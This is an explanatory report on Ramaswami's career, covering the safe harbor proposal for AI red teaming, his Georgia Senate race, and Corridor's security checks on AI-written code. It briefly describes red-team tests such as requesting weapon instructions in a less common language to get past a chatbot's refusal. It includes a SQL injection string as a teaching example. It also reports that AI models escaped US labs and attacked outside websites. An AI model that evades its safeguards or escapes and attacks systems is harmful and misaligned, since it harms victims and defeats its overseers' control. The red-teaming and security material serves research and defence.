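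The cybersecurity conclusion has held up least well. It depended on better models not greatly changing the balance between attackers and defenders, which the flaw-finding models of 2026 have put in doubt. It also depended on defenders investing in the new tools, which large companies can do but volunteer maintainers often can't.

The evidence that the best models can find flaws shows what models are capable of, and much of it comes from closed models. It doesn't prove that open models have caused a wave of attacks. Showing marginal risk would require cases where attackers used open weights to do something a closed service would have prevented. The absence of known cases was stronger evidence of low risk in early 2024, when the models were weak, than it is now. The 2024 finding of low marginal risk is best read as a finding about models like Llama 2.

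### Why outside testers feared being banned

The fourth publication covers closed models, which outsiders can access only through the developer. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for instructions to make a weapon, first directly and then in a less common language, to see whether it still refuses. This work is useful, but it closely resembles misuse, and the major companies' terms of service generally prohibited it.

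In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies. A company could close a tester's account or sue the tester for breaking its terms. A ban could also end a researcher's unrelated work on the same system. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of enforcement decisions, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

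"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation after he investigated whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Its terms warned people who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

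Fear of a ban can change what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues say some may choose milder tests, delay publication or tell only a few contacts about a flaw. Many work on Llama models instead, because these don't require an account that could be suspended. That's an advantage of open weights, but it also means testers may neglect the closed systems that most of the public uses.

It is hard to judge how common these effects are, because the evidence comes largely from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They withheld most details of the suspensions to protect people's identities, and they note that their sample leaves out researchers who were scared off altogether. The policies themselves are easier to check, and they did give companies the power to punish useful research.

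### Two promises and a judge of good faith

A safe harbor is a commitment not to punish good-faith researchers who follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two safe harbors, one against lawsuits and one against loss of access, because legal protection alone is of little use to a researcher who has lost access.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company would promise not to sue testers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, or under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. It would also waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. The promise would bind only the company, so prosecutors could still charge testers. Producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose, and the paper calls for government guidance on such cases.

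The technical safe harbor covers accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise legitimate research, even research that might embarrass it, and would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and usually keep the details private for about 90 days to give the company time to fix the flaws.

Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for traditional security research, but they reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbor to be that someone other than the company makes this decision, because a company is a poor judge of a researcher who has just criticised it. In a lawsuit, a court could examine what the researcher had done. For account bans, they suggest that universities or nonprofits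 approve researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer hear appeals.

Suppose a university team wants to test whether a chatbot will write racist abuse. The team registers its members, dates and topic before it starts. When the company's software flags the account, staff look up the registration and check that the team belongs to a recognised institution, that the flagged requests fit the plan, and that nobody has published a flaw too early. If the company suspends the account anyway, the team can appeal and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

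One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, which others can examine afterwards, so a fraudster who uses the model to steal money gains nothing by claiming to be a tester. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, where a court can look at the evidence before deciding, but weaker for account suspensions, because a criminal may need access for only a few hours and can do the damage before anyone reviews the claim. Having researchers register in advance helps, since the company could still suspend any unregistered account at once.

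But registration brings back some of the favouritism the proposal was meant to reduce. Southen appears on the paper without an institution, and an independent artist like him could fail the first check. A fair scheme would need a route for people whose best credential is the quality of their past work. The paper calls for more evidence on the trade-off between wider access and misuse.

### After the proposal

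In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues called this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope ambiguous. Cohere, another AI developer, had no safe harbor but allowed deliberate stress testing if users reported the results. It is unclear how many of the other companies had adopted either protection by 2026.

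An open letter supporting both safe harbors gathered more than 350 signatures, showing that many people besides the paper's 23 authors shared their concern. The letter did not require any company to act.

A 2023 petition asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would let researchers bypass digital locks when investigating bias in generative AI. Researchers behind the safe harbor proposal backed an exemption in a comment to the office, but it is unclear whether Ramaswami signed it. The government refused the exemption in October 2024 because it found that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from the copyright rule. Testers banned by a company would therefore have stayed banned even with an exemption, which is the problem the technical safe harbor was designed to solve.

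## The 2024 Georgia Senate campaign and the security company Corridor

In December 2023 Ramaswami gave up his other commitments to run for the Georgia State Senate as a Democrat in District 48, which includes his hometown, Johns Creek. He writes that he also stopped coding regularly, for the first time since elementary school.

Ramaswami's opponent was Shawn Still, the Republican incumbent and owner of a swimming pool company. In December 2020, Still acted as secretary at a meeting in the state Capitol where 16 Republicans cast electoral votes for Donald Trump, although Joe Biden had won Georgia. A grand jury indicted Still in August 2023, together with Trump and 17 others, but 13 of the 16 Republicans never faced charges. Still pleaded not guilty to seven charges, according to Ballotpedia's *Shawn Still*.

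### "A good soldier"

Ramaswami was in law school, working on a similar case from Wisconsin, when he recognised the name of his own senator, Still, in testimony to the House committee on the 6 January attack. He told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *A Georgia Democrat seeks to unseat an indicted Trump elector*, that the electors' meeting was part of a "pattern" of undermining votes. He pointed to a lawsuit Still had filed over one county's results days before the meeting, and said Still had not taken enough responsibility when he testified.

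Still answered that he had been "a good soldier who did what he was told to do". He said party officials and lawyers had advised him to sign the documents to keep Trump's legal options open while a lawsuit was pending, and that his involvement ended when he left the meeting. He called Ramaswami "not remotely" qualified, saying he had only done internships.

Ramaswami called Still a "useful idiot for the Republican party", which implies that Still didn't understand what he was taking part in. That is close to Still's own defence. It is also a weaker charge than the one in Ramaswami's campaign op-ed, which grouped Still with Trump among election deniers who "aim to replace our votes with their lies".

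The case never reached trial. Georgia's courts removed the prosecutor, Fani Willis, because her romantic relationship with a lawyer she had chosen to lead the case created an "appearance of impropriety" (Brumback, 2025, *New prosecutor won’t pursue charges against Trump, Giuliani and others*). Peter Skandalakis, the head of the state's prosecutors' council, took over and dropped all the charges on 26 November 2025. A judge dismissed the case 44 minutes later (Arroyo, 2025, *Fulton County Judge Dismisses Georgia Conspiracy Case Against Trump*).

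Skandalakis wrote that Still and the two other indicted electors had relied on a lawyer they considered an expert, and "genuinely and sincerely believed" that they were acting lawfully. *Lawmakers, including former defendant, react to dismissal of Trump election case* (Tagami, 2025) also quotes the Democratic leader in the state senate, who called the dismissal a "setback for justice". The decision supports Still's account of his intentions, but it is a prosecutor's judgement, and no jury heard the evidence.

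Ramaswami had lost the election to Still a year earlier, by 46.4% to 53.6%, a margin of 6,910 votes. The district leans Republican, but the Democrat Raphael Warnock had carried it in his 2022 US Senate race, and Ramaswami hoped to win over the same voters. He raised $973,205, about twice what Ballotpedia lists for Still. Still's lead shrank from about 13 points in 2022 to about 7 in 2024. But he had faced a different Democrat in 2022, and about a third more people voted in 2024, so it is hard to separate the effects of the indictment, the money and the candidate.

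### Little about AI

Ramaswami's platform covered schools, gun safety, Medicaid and abortion rights, with a small part on technology. In a Ballotpedia candidate survey, he promised to make Georgia a "sustainable tech hub" and to make it easier for government to hire people who understand technology. On elections, he cited his record at CISA, promised to protect voting rights from "election deniers", and proposed an independent commission to draw legislative districts.

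He also told voters that his policy research and advocacy had led to the introduction of the Securing Open Source Software Act in Congress. His 2021 report had urged Congress to act, but Log4Shell later alarmed legislators, so his claim needs confirmation from somebody who worked on the bill.

His op-ed mentions AI once, as a new way of "generating and spreading false news" that threatens elections. He proposed bringing more technically skilled people into government through programs such as the Judicial Innovation Fellowship, which he had helped set up. He did not propose any AI law. He wrote little about AI policy there for someone whose name was on three AI policy publications that year, though voters in a state senate race may not have asked for more.

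### From old code to new code

The day after the election, Jack Cable phoned Ramaswami and suggested they start a company, according to Forbes' *These 26-Year-Old Founders Quit DHS* (2026). The two had met at Stanford. They launched Corridor about two months later, with Cable as chief executive and Ramaswami as chief technology officer. Ramaswami had gone back to programming after the campaign and tried Cursor, an AI code editor. He writes that a year's progress "astounded" him.

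When Corridor's founders were still its only staff, Ramaswami told The American Bazaar that he had moved from politics because some issues are "much bigger than just the local level" and the private sector matters too. He said AI was changing both attack and defence, because hackers were using it to find vulnerabilities more efficiently. Corridor planned to help large companies with old software, where millions of lines of code make security improvements seem impossible.

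By August 2025 Corridor had five employees and a product that found software flaws and sorted the reports that outside researchers submit for rewards. Axios' *Corridor raises $5.4M, hires Alex Stamos as security leader* reported a first funding round of $5.4 million, led by the investment firm Conviction, and the hiring of Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had known both founders as students. In March 2026 Corridor (2026) announced another $25 million at a $200 million valuation. Felicis led that round, and individual investors included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Cognition.

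By then the company was focusing on new code written by AI, which is produced faster than people can review it. Cable told Axios that engineers were writing code 5 to 10 times faster with AI. *Proactive Security for the Code Gen Era*, by Storm and Wang of Felicis, claims a much larger increase, from 100 lines a day to 8,000 an hour for good programmers, but cites no source.

Even at Cable's smaller figure, security reviewers would fall behind. Suppose a team of ten programmers writes 2,000 lines of code a day and one security reviewer can read all of it. If AI makes the programmers five times as fast, they write 10,000 lines a day, and the reviewer can still read only 2,000. The company can hire four more reviewers, slow the programmers down, or release 8,000 unreviewed lines a day.

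### One change on its way through Corridor

A programmer at an online shop might ask a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself, for a page where customers look up their orders by email address. The agent could write the database command in either of these ways:

```python
# Unsafe: pastes the visitor's text into the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

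# Safe: sends the visitor's text separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Both versions work when a visitor types an ordinary address. But if someone types `' OR '1'='1` into the unsafe version, the database returns every order whose address is blank or for which 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor sees everyone's orders. Programmers have known about this attack, called SQL injection, for decades.

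Corridor tries to prevent coding agents from writing unsafe code in the first place. When a programmer asks an agent for code, the product sends the agent security rules that fit the project, such as an instruction to keep visitors' text out of database commands. Corridor calls these rules "guardrails" and gives nearly the same example in its documentation. Teams can add their own rules. At this stage the rules are only advice, and an agent may not follow them.

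After the agent writes the code, Corridor can scan the change before the programmer saves it to the project's history. If the scan finds the unsafe line, Corridor reports the problem to the agent, which can then try again. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this feature is experimental and only monitors by default. Corridor's *Claude Code* explains how to edit a settings file so that the scan stops code with critical flaws.

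The programmer then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the change into the shared code. Corridor reviews it, usually within a minute or two, and comments on the affected lines. The programmer can push a fix, which triggers a new review, or mark the comment as a false alarm and explain why, as described in Corridor's *PR Reviews*.

Finally, a team can block a change from being merged until it passes. By default, according to Corridor's *GitHub*, a change fails if it has a flaw rated High or Critical. A page that exposes every customer's orders would presumably get one of those ratings. The team has to turn blocking on, and someone can still override it in GitHub, the service that hosts the code.

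A team that installs Corridor and changes no settings therefore gets a lot of advice but very little enforcement. This default is sensible because programmers soon turn off a tool that blocks their work over false alarms, but it makes the product's value depend heavily on how each customer configures it. The review also concentrates on the changed lines. If the new page is safe but relies on an old login check that doesn't work, the reviewing model has to detect a fault in unchanged code.

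### Does it work?

Neither Corridor's documentation nor the testimonials in its March 2026 press release include figures on how many flaws the product prevents. The founders told Forbes that their AI finds vulnerabilities better than a human does. Andrew Becherer, security chief at Sublime Security, a Corridor customer, said it had caught potentially severe flaws in Sublime's product before release. An engineer at another customer, Pylon, said his team ships code faster because it no longer waits for a person to find and fix security issues. These accounts are credible but limited, since neither customer gave a count or compared Corridor with another tool.

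The nearest measurement is for a different product, Cisco's free set of security rules for coding agents. In Cisco's test on 2,717 prompts, giving an agent the rules cut the warnings from an automated code scanner by 36%, from 415 to 264. This suggests that guidance like Corridor's, given before an agent writes code, is useful. But the test wasn't independent, and a scanner's warning isn't always a flaw that an attacker can use. Nearly two thirds of the warnings also remained, which is a reason to check the code afterwards as well.

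There is much better evidence that the problem is real. Veracode, which sells code security tools, tested more than 100 language models in 2025 and found known vulnerabilities in nearly half of the completed tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better, at one task in four. Later tests are harder, because the agent has to work inside a real project instead of writing a short snippet:

| Test | Tasks | Result |
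|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, from Carnegie Mellon University, as run by the security company Endor Labs in spring 2026 | 200, from 108 Python projects | Best setup: 84.4% of answers worked, 7.8% were also secure |
| SecureVibeBench, from Singapore Management University and others, 2026 | 105, from 41 projects in C and C++ | Best agent: 23.8% both worked and were secure |

The SusVibes results come from Compagna's *Agent Security League* (2026), and Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* describes the tasks. Vaughan (2026) describes how academics built SecureVibeBench from real vulnerabilities. The 23.8% figure is second-hand, from NameOcean's *The Reality Check Week*, but it matches 25 tasks out of 105. Another 2026 comparison, which combined SusVibes with a test of short snippets, found that the newest models' code worked in 83% to 95% of tasks, up from 44% to 61% for older models. According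 to SecurityBrief, only 24% to 36% of the newest models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw.

The researchers chose tasks where a real project had once had a vulnerability. Most everyday code has fewer opportunities for such mistakes, so the tests don't show that over 90% of all AI-written code is insecure. They also can't show that AI is worse than people, since human programmers had made many of the same mistakes first. They do show that code can pass its ordinary tests and still be unsafe, and that models have improved much more at passing those tests than at writing secure code. Endor Labs and Veracode both profit from alarm about this, but the academic test supports the same conclusion. Models released since the spring may do better.

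### Joining Cognition

Corridor joined Cognition on 28 October 2026. Cognition makes Devin, an AI coding agent, and in May 2026 it reported a $26 billion valuation and revenue running at $492 million a year (*More Devins in More Places*, 2026). Cognition's president, Russell Kaplan, had been one of Corridor's earliest advisers, and Stamos had moved to Cognition a month before Corridor joined. Cable and Ramaswami (2026) don't give a price in *Corridor is Joining Cognition*. They say they will work on the product Devin Security but don't give their titles, so Ramaswami's exact role is unclear.

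With Devin Security, Ramaswami returns to his original plan of repairing old code. Devin first maps the customer's systems with the customer's staff, then uses the map to search for flaws and rank them by how much damage an attacker could do. It reproduces each flaw on a separate virtual machine, writes a repair and tests it. According to Cognition's *Devin Security* (2026), it can do this in thousands of parallel sessions, and a person must approve any proposal to downgrade a risk. Cognition has published no success rate with these claims.

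Cognition now sells both Devin, an agent that writes code, and a product that checks code. The security team can pass what it learns directly to the people who build Devin, which should help them improve it. But a customer may reasonably want another company to check Devin's work, just as companies hire outside auditors to check their accounts.

### "The next 6–12 months"

Ramaswami's public statements on AI in these years are mostly short and related to his business. In his December 2025 essay, he wrote that technology was changing the world faster than "our stagnant institutions can handle", and that he wanted to help "shape and secure" that change. He made his boldest statement with Cable when they joined Cognition. They wrote that AI agents "can now execute end-to-end attack chains", from the first break-in to the final damage, and that the next 6 to 12 months are "the most consequential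 period in the history of cybersecurity".

Events that summer support the first claim. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday'* that AI models had escaped from US labs and attacked other companies and government websites. The title is Stamos's prediction about ransomware gangs. Microsoft publishes its security fixes each month on Patch Tuesday, and attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. If AI lets them build an attack overnight, anyone who takes a week to install the fix is exposed for most of that week.

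But those incidents involved the labs' own models, and Stamos thinks criminals have barely begun to use AI for faster and larger attacks. He expects gangs to automate every step. He also thinks the problems "can be fixed" and recommends getting to work "instead of freaking out". Cable similarly told Forbes in March that AI attacks mostly exploit known kinds of flaws, which AI is also good at preventing.

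The claim that the coming year will be the most consequential ever is much weaker. Cable and Ramaswami don't say how they would measure consequence or which earlier period they have in mind, and the year doesn't end until October 2027. They were also announcing a security product, and a deadline helps to sell one. It is plausible that the year will matter a great deal, because so much old code has flaws that machines can now find, but ranking it above every earlier period is a guess.

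Stamos's more specific worry is that attackers will run open-weight models on cheap hardware for almost nothing, while a school district or a small bank can't afford the best closed models. This matters for the 2024 paper on open models, in which Ramaswami and his co-authors assumed that defenders would keep access to the best tools. Cognition has promised enterprise customers hundreds of millions of dollars in credits, including free scans, but it is not clear that a school district would qualify.
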